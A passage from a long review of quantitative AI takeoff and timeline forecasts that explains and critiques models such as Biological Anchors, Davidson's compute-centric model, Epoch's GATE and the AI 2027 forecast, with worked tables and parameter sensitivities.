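If efficiency had grown 3.2-fold a year instead of threefold, r would have exceeded 1, and nobody knows the growth rate that precisely. This estimate of r also applies to the case where compute and staff grow together. With compute fixed, Ho and Whitfill reduce it to a third under their preferred assumptions.

### Why results from chess may not carry over

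None of these fields closely resembles a leading AI laboratory. The Stockfish estimate measures returns to tests, which use computing power, whereas the question about takeoff is what happens when research labour multiplies and computing power doesn't. The estimates for vision and reinforcement learning count authors, but those authors also got better chips every year, so some of the progress credited to them may have come from the hardware. Correcting for that would lower r.

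Ideas also move between fields. Ho and Whitfill mention residual connections, a way of wiring neural networks that came to language models from computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out the people who invented it. A broader count would include universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than in companies, and slower growth in the input means a higher r. So some of the known errors raise the estimate of r and others lower it, by unknown amounts.

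Even measuring chess progress involves a choice. Chess strength is rated on the Elo scale, and Stockfish has improved by a fairly modest number of points. Erdil and colleagues converted points into efficiency by asking how much extra computing time would produce the same gain, so a version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. This conversion is sensible, but counting Elo points directly would have given a different growth rate and therefore a different r.

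Ho and Whitfill worry more about the range of the data. Jones's equation describes an economy in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, but takeoff models apply it to research labour that grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no limit on parallel work, so a large enough staff could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In reality, researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a version in which the current quality of software limits how much progress additional research can produce at once. His version is more plausible, but it has another parameter, ρ, and is harder to estimate.

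The equation also treats a smarter researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year students would outperform Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The assumption could bias the forecast either way, since smarter AI might be worth far more than extra copies, but intelligence may also have improved much more slowly than efficiency.

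### Tasks that stay with humans

So far the model has assumed that AI does all the research. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. Machines take over one task after another, and the tasks that remain limit overall growth. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that live entertainment takes a growing share of spending because its productivity hardly rises.

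Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research. If AI can do a share f of the tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, the most that a human staff L can ever achieve with unlimited AI labour is

L × (1 − f)^(−1/(1−σ))

The table shows research output when human labour is 1 and σ is 0.5. AI labour is in the same units, so 100 means a hundred AI researchers for every human one.

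| AI labour | 50% of tasks automated | 90% automated | 99% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 55 | 101 |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 99 | 5,050 |

With half the tasks automated, ten thousand AI researchers per human raise output only fourfold. With 90% automated, output can rise at most 100-fold. If the last tenth of the tasks stayed permanently with a fixed human staff, research output would level off at that ceiling, and Jones's equation would give slowing growth for any β above zero, however high r was.

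The height of the ceiling depends strongly on σ. With 90% of tasks automated, it is close to 10 if σ is near zero, 100 if σ is 0.5 and 100,000 if σ is 0.8. Efficiency could improve enormously before reaching a ceiling of 100,000. The argument is therefore decisive only for someone who thinks σ is low and expects a sizeable share of research to remain unautomated.

Rich countries automated a great deal of work over two centuries without a lasting rise in their growth rates, which is some evidence for the Baumol effect. Aghion and co-authors can explain this, since automated tasks become cheap and the economy spends more of its income on the others. But this doesn't show that some research tasks will always need humans. In Tadepalli's model, as in Kwa's, the human share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Progress in Tadepalli's model can still explode if the share shrinks and efficiency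 improves, both fast enough. The model therefore replaces the assumption of full automation with one about the speed of automation.

### Explosive growth in the whole economy

Economists have asked the same question about output as a whole. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) put the main models into a common framework. They say AI can make capital "self-replicate", when machines can do the work needed to produce more machines, and "self-improve", when machines also do the research. They conclude that sufficiently advanced AI would probably do both. But they note that most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, σ, below 1, in which case better machines alone change little and labour remains the bottleneck. Rapid growth requires AI to change the production function itself.

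*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% in a year. It finds that standard growth models generally predict this once AI can replace human labour across most tasks, even though r for the whole economy is only about 0.32. The threshold of 1 for r applies when chips are fixed. If extra output can pay for more machines and more AI workers, returns to capital add to returns to research, and an exponent on capital above 0.68 is enough.

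They also calculated that growth could pass 30% without any technological progress, because companies could buy AI workers. At the hardware prices they assumed, running as much computation as a human brain would cost about $15,000, and the economy would have to save 20% of its income to grow that fast, which Western countries have done in the past. The result is very sensitive to the estimate of how much computation the brain does. By their formula, if the true figure were five times as high, the required saving rate would be 62%.

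Davidson and colleagues link several feedback loops. Their condition for an explosion, with rounded numbers, is

0.5 × f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_h > 1

where the four shares are how much of the work AI does in general research, in production, in software research and in hardware research. Hardware counts for so much because they take r for chips to be 5, from the long record of Moore's law. On this condition, automating just over 20% of hardware research would be enough by itself. That is hard to believe, and the reason lies in the form of the equation. They combine human and AI labour in a Cobb-Douglas function, so any automated share, however small, lets AI labour raise output without limit. With σ at 0.5, automating 20% of hardware research could never raise its output by more than 56%.

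Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, the difficulty of making AI do what people want, slow automation and a preference for goods made by people. They don't think any of the nine rules it out. They argue that regulation would have to hold worldwide and for a long time to prevent it, and that many of the other objections come without numbers. That complaint is fair, but an unquantified bottleneck can still be real, and they concede that the growth models are being applied far outside the range where anybody has tested them. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Trammell and Korinek report that figure as conditional on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, which is a weaker claim. In 2021, Davidson had given 30%, also conditional on sufficiently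 advanced AI arriving.

### Ord on the power law

In all the models above, the speed of progress depends on A raised to a constant power. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that this power law is an assumption, and that it creates the sharp divide between exponential growth and a curve that becomes infinite at a definite date.

He replaces A^p with any function F(A), so that dA/dt = F(A). A small rise in A takes a time equal to the size of the rise divided by F(A). Adding up all these times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

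t* = ∫ dA / F(A), from the starting level to infinity

If the sum is finite, as it is when F(A) is A^p with p above 1, the curve has a vertical asymptote. But if F(A) is A × log A, the sum grows without limit. The logarithm of A then grows exponentially, so A overtakes every exponential curve but is still finite at every date. Ord suggests that such a law might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes more productive in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. Total progress is then proportional to A × log A.

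Ord admits that this case is narrow. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 brings the asymptote back, and a little more duplicated effort could push growth below exponential. His stronger argument is that each improvement takes time to pass through a loop in which AI researchers find a better method, somebody builds a new system with it, and the new system starts work. He calls the length of one round the generation time. In a differential equation it is zero, because any gain adds to the speed of progress at once.

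Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. The sequence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. It grows faster than any exponential, but if rounds have a fixed length, A stays finite over any finite period, because only finitely many rounds fit into it and each adds a finite amount. Under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round takes one unit, the sequence has only reached 2 by then.

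An asymptote therefore requires the rounds to get shorter, and quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet it, because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. A must also grow without bound, but adding 1 each round is enough, and no amount of improvement per round can make up for rounds that shorten too slowly.

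The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an early example in 1985. If AIs doing research take two years to double the speed of computers, they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after takes six months, and so on, reaching infinite speed after four years. Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum generation time. Redesigning the software around an AI model may take seconds, but training a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print advanced chips takes decades. The quick improvement loops affect only a small part of the system and would soon run out of gains.

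He expects growth to speed up as automation shortens the rounds, then settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally level off as AI approaches some limit of algorithms, hardware or data. Even if Solomonoff's rounds could never take less than a month, computers would be 32 times as fast after just under four years and then double in speed every month.

### What defenders of the power law can answer

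Defenders of these models can say that they never expected progress to become infinite. Ord agrees that a model can fit well over a limited range, and that an asymptote only means the model must stop applying before that point. A software intelligence explosion requires only self-sustaining acceleration, not an asymptote. With F(A) = A × log A, or with improving returns in rounds of fixed length, progress accelerates without an asymptote. An r above 1 would then correctly indicate an explosion, even if the predicted curve was wrong. In Tadepalli's power-law model, the same condition produces both the acceleration and the asymptote, so one doesn't occur without the other.

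How much the equation's form matters depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. The table compares the earlier example, a power law with p = 1.2, to two alternatives that start at the same growth rate. In the first, the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A, initially as fast as under the power law. The second keeps the power law, but improvements arrive only once every three months, in steps sized so that p = 1 would still give threefold growth a year.

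| Years | Power law | Logarithmic form | Three-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 18 | 16 | 14 |
| 3 | 217 | 106 | 98 |
| 4 | 38,000 | 1,100 | 1,400 |
| 5 | infinite after 4.6 years | 22,000 | 89,000 |

The choice hardly matters for the first two years, which supports the defenders. It changes the result by a factor of two in the third year and by a factor of about 30 in the fourth. The power law is therefore safe to use for forecasting when AI reaches ten times its starting efficiency, but perhaps not for forecasting when it reaches superintelligence.

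Erdil and colleagues argue for Jones's equation on the grounds that it fits any field where exponentially growing research eventually produces exponentially growing results, and many technologies have behaved roughly like that. This is some reason to prefer it to A × log A, which has no comparable record. But that record comes from times when human researchers did the work and a new generation of them took years to train. It provides little evidence on whether the exponents would stay constant while AI improved a thousandfold.

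Ord's objection to local measurements is harder to answer. Suppose a laboratory found that a 1% rise in efficiency raised the speed of progress by 1.2%. Under a power law, that one measurement would be enough to project later growth, because p is the same at every level. Without the power law, returns could fall later and the acceleration could stop, or slow early growth could become explosive. Even successive monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would not indicate an asymptote, since a curve whose growth rate rises by the same amount each month never reaches one.

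Defenders of these models have a good answer on units. Ord points out that a quantity such as chess strength can grow exponentially on one scale and linearly on another, so whether intelligence is accelerating depends on the scale chosen. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because doubling it halves the computation needed. However, he notes that the model then describes growth in the supply of AI labour, not in intelligence. He regards it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

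Generation time is easier to observe than β. Ord proposes that governments require AI companies to report how long their rounds take, especially for the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times fell from months to weeks as AI took over the research, the continuous equation would become a better approximation. If they stayed at several months, the three-month column would be more accurate, which still shows a hundredfold gain in three years if p is 1.2.

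## Compute-based takeoff models, 2020 to early 2025

The growth equation gives the shape of a takeoff, but to date it, a forecaster also needs to know how much better AI has to become and how fast companies will add chips and researchers. Between 2020 and early 2025, forecasters built three models that measure all of this in computation. Each later model calculated something that the previous one had taken as given.

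### Biological Anchors

Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, published the draft report known as Biological Anchors in September 2020. She estimated when somebody could afford to train "transformative" AI, which she pictured as a system able to do almost any job that people can do remotely, including scientific research. She measured the computation needed for training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

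Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra estimated the number from biology. Her main anchors start from the computation that a human brain performs, assume an AI model of matching size, and work out how much training data such a model needs. The result also depends on how long the model must run before it gets feedback on its performance, because slower feedback means that learning takes more computation. One extreme anchor counts the computation performed by all animal brains over the course of evolution. The weighted combination of anchors gave a median requirement of about 10^35 FLOP, a trillion times as much as GPT-3.

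Cotra compared this requirement with three projected trends. The computation that a dollar buys and algorithmic efficiency would each double about every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would rise quickly while budgets were small. She expected this growth to slow in the 2040s or 2050s, when a run would cost tens of billions of dollars.

In a simplified version of Cotra's model, 10^23 FLOP cost $1 million in 2020, at her assumed price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Over 30 years, hardware and algorithms would each improve 4,096-fold, or about 17 million-fold together. To reach 10^35 FLOP by 2050, her original median, the budget would have to grow 60,000-fold, to $60 billion. The table assumes the budget grows at a steady rate and changes one other input at a time.

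| Change | Year in which a training run reaches the requirement |
|---|---|
| None | 2050 |
| Requirement ten times lower | 2047–48 |
| Requirement a thousand times lower | 2042–43 |
| Algorithmic efficiency doubles every 16 months | 2044 |
| Algorithmic efficiency triples every year | 2036 |

An error in the requirement shifts the date by a fixed number of years, while an error in a growth rate gets worse every year. Most early critics attacked the strange-looking anchors, but an error in the algorithmic trend could distort the forecast more, and Cotra had spent less time on that trend than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because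 researchers can tune their methods to a simple benchmark but not to a system that nobody has built. Her argument was sensible, and she said others might reasonably adjust the figure the other way.

All three trends were exogenous, so AI could not speed up its own development in the model. The report also left out events that might stop AI research. A reader commenting on *two year update on my personal ai timelines* pointed out that governments could easily control chip factories, and that a 20-year regulatory delay would make every forecast of this kind look bad.

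### What moved the forecast, and what should have

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) raised Cotra's probability of transformative AI by 2036 from her original 15% to 35%. It also gave a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her median moved from about 2050 to 2040, as Stein-Perlman (2022) reported in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*.

The most important change was that Cotra lowered the requirement to AI that could automate most machine-learning research, which she thought would soon help to build everything else. A system for one field can be smaller, and coding gives quick feedback, so training it should take less computation. She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated, which moves the forecast about 2.5 years earlier in the simplified model. However, new research on training suggested that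 larger models needed more data than she had assumed. Data should grow in proportion to a model's size, rather than to its size raised to the power 0.8, so a model a thousand times larger would need a thousand times as much data instead of 250 times.

The revision therefore came mainly from changing the requirement, although Cotra also began to allow for research speeding up as investment grew. A commenter asked whether she still expected algorithmic efficiency to double only every 2.5 years, when newer data suggested a doubling time of about one year.

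*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares Cotra's forecast with later measurements by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The effective compute behind the largest training runs had grown 10.7-fold a year, because each year physical compute grew 3.6-fold and algorithms became three times as efficient. Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and they improved by 200%. The post's explanation is that progress looks slow on an old, easy task such as matching AlexNet, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and much faster at the frontier.

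Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as most forecasters now consider likely. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research had warned that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the price and efficiency trends instead of distributions. The blogger Nostalgebraist had objected that the forecast mostly restated an assumption that Moore's law (the long, steady fall in the cost of computation) would continue. He added, almost in passing, that the algorithmic trend rested on one paper about image classifiers. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* considers this aside more important than his main objection, and the table supports that view.

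### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023, Tom Davidson published a model in which AI speeds up two of the trends that Cotra had held fixed. In the model, companies train larger AI systems each year. AI can do a task once a training run is large enough for that task and there are enough chips to run the AI. Human workers move at once to the tasks that remain. AI labour then adds to research on chips and algorithms, the growth equation converts that research into progress, and the next system can do more tasks.

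Investment creates another feedback loop. When AI can do 6% of cognitive tasks, investors "wake up" and spending starts to grow faster. Davidson based this faster growth rate on wartime munitions production and past booms in the chip industry.

Davidson's central run assumes that AI needs 10^36 FLOP of training, measured with 2022 algorithms, to do all the cognitive work people were paid for in 2022. The *effective FLOP gap* is the ratio of that requirement to the one for the first 20% of this work, weighted by economic value. He put the gap at 10,000, so AI reaches 20% at 10^32 FLOP. In the central run, AI reaches 20% around 2036 and full automation around 2040, a takeoff of roughly 3.5 years. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives his median date for full automation as 2043, presumably from simulations that varied the inputs.

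The length of takeoff depends on how wide the gap is and how fast effective compute crosses it. On the simplified trends from Biological Anchors, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude would take ten years. Crossing them in 3.5 years takes average growth of 14-fold a year, and the two feedback loops account for the faster growth. Epoch later measured growth of 10.7-fold a year. If companies could sustain that pace, the crossing would take 3.9 years without any feedback.

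Davidson gave a rough calculation of how strong the research loop could become. It assumes that 20,000 good researchers double algorithmic efficiency in two years, and that a doubling has become 100 times harder by the time AI can do everything. One doubling then takes 4 million researcher-years. If a company trained the AI with 10^32 FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same chips could run about 100 million copies, which would do that work in a few weeks. The calculation leaves out the chips that experiments need.

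Until AI can do every task, the tasks it can't do limit its effect. Davidson combined tasks with a CES function in which they are complements, both for output and for the two kinds of research. He made the bottlenecks weaker in research than in the rest of the economy. He argued from a thought experiment that billions of copies of the smartest people, running at 100 times human speed, could accelerate research far more than they could increase the supply of ordinary goods and services. That is plausible, but it is an intuition about the elasticity of substitution, σ, not a measurement. A Cobb-Douglas function would have given a faster takeoff.

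### Which inputs matter most

Davidson varied the inputs one at a time around their central values and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless full automation needed a very large amount of computation. With that requirement fixed, he found that a wider gap slows takeoff but makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI starts to help with research earlier. A detailed review of the model, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, calls the gap "probably the most important input".

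The reviewer also sharply criticized the evidence for the gap's size. Davidson considered how much computation separates weak Go players from strong ones, how animals' abilities vary with brain size, and how AI performance varies between tasks. His estimates ran from one to nine orders of magnitude, with four the most likely. The reviewer objected that the gap should measure the distance between the easiest and hardest paid work for an AI. The range of skill within one game is weak evidence of that distance, since AI had passed the best humans at Go while it still could not do most jobs. Several of the other clues are lower bounds, and Davidson averaged them. If three arguments establish lower bounds of one, two and four orders of magnitude, the gap is at least four, and the average of 2.3 is too low. The reviewer thought eight orders were possible. Crossing a gap that large would take seven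 years at the central run's average pace.

The model's code contained a less visible assumption. Users enter the requirement for full automation and the gap, and a formula sets all the other thresholds. A critic who read the code noticed that the formula also stretches the part of the curve below 20% automation. The table gives the FLOP needed for each level of automation, first with Davidson's central values and then for someone who thinks the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder but hasn't changed their mind about the first 20%.

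| Share of tasks automated | Central values | Hardest tasks 1,000 times harder |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |

Raising the difficulty of the hardest tasks has also lowered the difficulty of the easiest ones. As a result, AI reaches 6% about 2.5 years sooner in the second case, so the investment boom also starts sooner. There is no reason to expect this in reality, and a user who changes the inputs in the online version would never see the cause.

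The critic wrote an alternative formula that does not change the lower thresholds, and tested both formulas on another scenario, in which a single trick takes AI almost directly from 20% to full automation at 10^32 FLOP. The alternative brings full automation forward by 3.4 years. Davidson's formula brings it forward by only a little over a year, because it also makes the first tasks harder and delays the investment boom. Both formulas represent the same belief about the gap, so the difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

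### Objections and Davidson's replies

In a forum exchange, a reader doubted whether the growth equation has enough evidence behind it to support a forecast. Davidson replied that the studies the reader cited mostly concerned poor countries catching up with rich ones, or older models without diminishing returns, and that he knew of no better method. If research input grows at its historical rate, his equation gives the same forecast as extending the trend. If input grows faster, the equation predicts faster progress, while the extended trend stays the same. This is a good argument for including research input, but it doesn't establish how much more progress the additional research will produce. Davidson accepted that the historical relation might fail, and used wide ranges for the returns to research in his simulations.

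He conceded more on missing inputs. The costs of energy and chipmaking enter the model only through the trend in computation per dollar, and data doesn't appear at all, which he called a significant limitation. Data could matter a great deal. A commenter on Cotra's revision compared the 22 trillion data points that her median model would need with an estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public text. The supply of public text isn't a hard limit, because developers can also use video, private text and AI-generated data, but a model without data can't be used to estimate what those alternatives would cost.

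The definition of automation causes a different problem. The same reviewer argued that the industrial revolution had automated perhaps 70% of work, measured by its value before the machines arrived, and that people then found other things to do. Davidson agreed about the history but didn't think it undermined his report. His list of tasks is fixed in 2022, and a task loses value once machines do it cheaply, so the date when AI passes 20% automation depends on which year's prices the modeller uses. The reviewer suggested weighting tasks by their value in 2000 or 2010 to see how much this matters.

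Davidson also measured what AI could do, although companies take time to reorganise their work around it. He allowed for this delay partly by choosing a narrower gap, but the reviewer doubted that a narrower gap could stand in for a delay. A minimum delay before improvements reach users would limit the acceleration however narrow the gap is, much as Ord's generation time does. Davidson accepted a related point about workers. He wrote that assuming they move instantly to other tasks makes sense when a coding assistant does part of a programmer's job, but not when AI replaces a whole occupation. He expected delays to slow the economy more than AI research, where few people lose their entire job at once.

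The reviewer also disputed multiplying physical compute by algorithmic efficiency. The transformer, the design behind current language models, improves faster with scale than the LSTM, an older design. From published measurements of both, the reviewer calculated that the transformer's advantage would grow about 150-fold between training runs of 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP. Three more advances of that kind would together give a factor of several million, more than the central gap. This calculation extrapolates over twelve orders of magnitude from one pair of designs, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. But the reviewer also concluded that algorithms should improve faster on harder tasks, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* explains Cotra's error the same way.

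These objections add to the suspicion of false precision. The reviewer compared the project to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity, and expected reality to differ substantially from the model. The critic of the code objected to presenting Davidson's findings about slow takeoffs as facts about the world. For example, if AI is hard to fit into companies, takeoff may be slower, but investment may also be lower, so full automation would arrive later, not earlier. Changing only the gap can't show this. For similar reasons, the reviewer asked for sensitivity tests that average over the other inputs, and for tests that vary two inputs at once.

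Davidson's simulations covered some of this uncertainty but not sudden jumps in ability. To account for those, he raised his own probability of a very fast takeoff by 5 to 10%. The reviewer put more weight on such jumps and thought that a new prompting trick or design might produce the remaining gains in ability within a few years. In 2024, the length of tasks AI could complete began to grow visibly faster with systems that reason at length before they answer. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* does not count this as a break with the existing approach.

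The reviewer had also proposed starting the model in an earlier year and comparing its output with what followed. John Crox did something similar in 2025, when he put Epoch's measured growth rates into Davidson's model, which then predicted full automation in 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that this date matches current opinion and counts it as a success for the method. The result shows how much the model's earlier date depended on the growth rates. But agreement with other forecasts doesn't test the model against events, particularly when the forecasters have seen the same data.

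### GATE and the forward-looking investor

Davidson considered his treatment of investment a significant weakness. In his model, companies' spending follows one trend before the wake-up and another after it, and companies don't weigh costs against future profits. Epoch AI addressed this in the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025).

GATE has an imaginary planner who runs the world economy. Each year the planner divides output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, research on chips and research on algorithms, and divides the chips between training AI and running it. More computation for training lets AI do more kinds of work, and more computation for running it adds "digital workers" to each kind. Up to a limit, computation used to run AI can also replace training. In one of the paper's examples, allowing a system 100 times as much computation per task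 has the same effect as a tenfold increase in training. The planner chooses the allocations for all years at once to maximize the total value of present and future consumption.

In the basic version of GATE, the planner knows exactly how much work each future amount of compute will automate. Investment can therefore rise long before AI visibly affects the economy, whereas investors in Davidson's model wait until AI can do 6% of tasks. The planner also has reason to invest early because building quickly is expensive. Chip factories take years to build, and GATE makes each additional chip more expensive the faster the stock grows. With illustrative values (a cost exponent of 3 and an adjustment time of one year), quadrupling the stock within a year costs three times as much as doubling it in each of two years, so a planner who expects to need four times as many chips will start early. But starting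 too early is wasteful, because chips lose about 30% of their capacity or value each year and later ones will be better.

Real investors know less than the model's planner and gain less from their investments. A company that discovers a better algorithm captures only part of the benefit, because competitors copy it, but the planner counts all of it. Epoch AI warns that this may put a "substantial upward bias" into the results. The early investment figures are therefore better read as the amount worth investing if the assumptions were true and everyone knew it than as a forecast of what companies will spend.

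Two optional additions to GATE make its planner more cautious. One lowers the returns the planner expects from research. The other makes the planner unsure how far automation will go, with several possible curves that look the same at first and then level off at different heights. The possibility of a plateau can lead the planner to invest less, but the curve that turns out to be true always reaches full automation.

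Other simplifications affect the results in both directions. GATE doesn't model data shortages, so it may predict automation too early. It also holds total factor productivity constant outside AI, so AI can add workers but can't improve technology in general. The paper says this may make its economic results too conservative, but the assumption keeps the model practical to solve. If AI research raised productivity everywhere, growth could become explosive for many parameter values, consumption would have no upper bound, and the planner's calculation would be hard to solve. A steadier growth rate after full automation therefore results partly from this choice. GATE also doesn't calculate wages, prices or interest rates. Investors' expectations affect these today, so they could have provided an early check on the results.

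Making investment endogenous replaced Davidson's two spending trends with several other numbers. One is the discount rate, which sets how much the planner cares about the future and defaults to 5% a year, within a range of 3 to 7%. Benefits 30 years away count 3.3 times as much at 3% as at 7%, so the rate affects how much the planner should spend on chips now. Economists have studied such preferences for decades, which gives the discount rate an advantage over a guess about how investors will behave after a wake-up. But they studied ordinary households and public projects, not companies racing to build AI.

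GATE's substitution parameter ρ is also set from outside the model. Its default of −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.61, is roughly the midpoint of estimates for whole economies. None of those estimates were measured on tasks shared between people and AI. With this default, if AI has automated half of all tasks, AI labour is unlimited and displaced workers move to the other half, the economy's total labour input can rise at most 5.8-fold. The limit is 2.3-fold at ρ = −5 and 64-fold at ρ = −0.2, the ends of the range GATE allows.

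The returns to chip research are just as uncertain. GATE's default values imply an r of 1.8 for hardware, while Davidson and colleagues used 5 in their work on growth explosions. Users still have to enter the computation required for full automation and the size of the gap below it, over which GATE spreads automation evenly. If the gap is four orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute automates another quarter of the work that people still do at the start of the gap.

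## AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model, 2025 to 2026

Biological Anchors, Davidson's model and GATE all needed a figure for the computation that full automation would take, which nobody could measure. By 2025 forecasters had an alternative, because METR had begun to publish the time horizons of AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes with a stated probability. The AI Futures Project extrapolated the trend in time horizons to the point where AI could replace programmers.

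### The two calculations behind AI 2027

In April 2025 the group published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group wrote it because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Two calculations supported the story: a timelines forecast of when a company will have a superhuman coder, and a takeoff forecast of how fast AI improves from there.

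The simpler version of the timelines forecast extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can do. In early 2025 that length was 15 minutes at 80% reliability, and the forecasters assumed it would at first double in 4.5 months. They decided what length a superhuman coder would need to reach, counted the doublings up to it, and added a few months for the system to become cheap. They then shortened the result because they expected AI to speed up research along the way.

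The forecasters preferred a second, more complicated version. It starts from the date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. It then extends the time horizon to a lower threshold and adds delays totaling about two years for the differences between benchmark tasks and real work.

The takeoff forecast covers three further steps, from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, then to a superintelligent AI researcher, then to superintelligence in every field. The group estimated how long each step would take human researchers without AI's help. It also assigned each milestone a research speed-up: 5-fold for the superhuman coder, 25-fold for the superhuman researcher, 250-fold for the superintelligent researcher and 2,000-fold for full superintelligence. A step that would take people ten years would take about five months at a 25-fold speed-up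 and two weeks at a 250-fold speed-up. The forecasters chose the size of the acceleration at each milestone, whereas in Davidson's model the growth equation produces it.

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | 15 minutes, with no range | METR's measurements |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9) | Judgement, informed by METR's 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024 |
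| Shape of the trend | Roughly 40% exponential, 40% faster than exponential | Judgement |
| Shortening of each doubling on the faster curve | 10%, with no range | Judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland) or 1.5 months (his co-author Nikola Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Speed-up of research by AI in early 2025 | About 10% | Judgement |
| Date when AI matches the best human on RE-Bench | A separate range from each forecaster | Judgement, informed by a fitted curve |
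| Speed-up at each later milestone | 5 to 2,000 times | Judgement |

### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by a computational physicist under the pseudonym titotal. Titotal read the timelines forecast's code and tried to reproduce its curves.

On the faster curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T₀ and each later one is shorter by a fraction s, then n doublings take

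T = T₀ × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

T never exceeds T₀/s, however large n becomes, and with the central values that limit is 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it started. The table gives the months needed to reach Lifland's ten-year threshold. The figures assume a 2,000-hour working year and exclude AI's help with research.

| Starting horizon | Exponential curve | Faster curve |
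|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 | 37 |
| 15 seconds | 100 | 41 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 | 45 |

An AI system with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds could do nothing useful, but starting from that horizon delays the superhuman coder by only eight months on the faster curve, compared with more than 13 years on the exponential curve. The faster curve also makes the threshold matter little. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, but the difference adds less than eight months.

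A Reddit user ran the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. In the runs that used the faster curve, which produced most of the early dates, the curve's assumed shape largely determined the arrival date. Many runs used other curves, so the starting horizon did affect the overall forecast.

The fraction s had far more influence. Reaching the ten-year threshold takes 51 months if s is 5% and 28 months if it is 15%. Every simulation in the original forecast set s to exactly 10%, so the published range of dates left out the uncertainty about one of the forecast's most influential inputs.

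The group's arguments for the faster curve were weak, and one of them counted against it. AI companies had begun to release systems sooner after training them, which the forecasters took as a sign of acceleration. But if companies had held older systems longer before release, the systems were developed further apart than their release dates suggest, and recent progress was slower than it looked. The group also argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for year-long projects. The recent drop in METR's doubling time was better evidence, but it rested on a few data points and was equally consistent with a faster exponential.

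The code applied the speed-up from AI's help with research to every run, so the runs labelled "exponential" also grew faster than exponentially. When titotal ran the same equation backwards, it implied that AI research was about two thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's contribution over that period was 3 to 30%.

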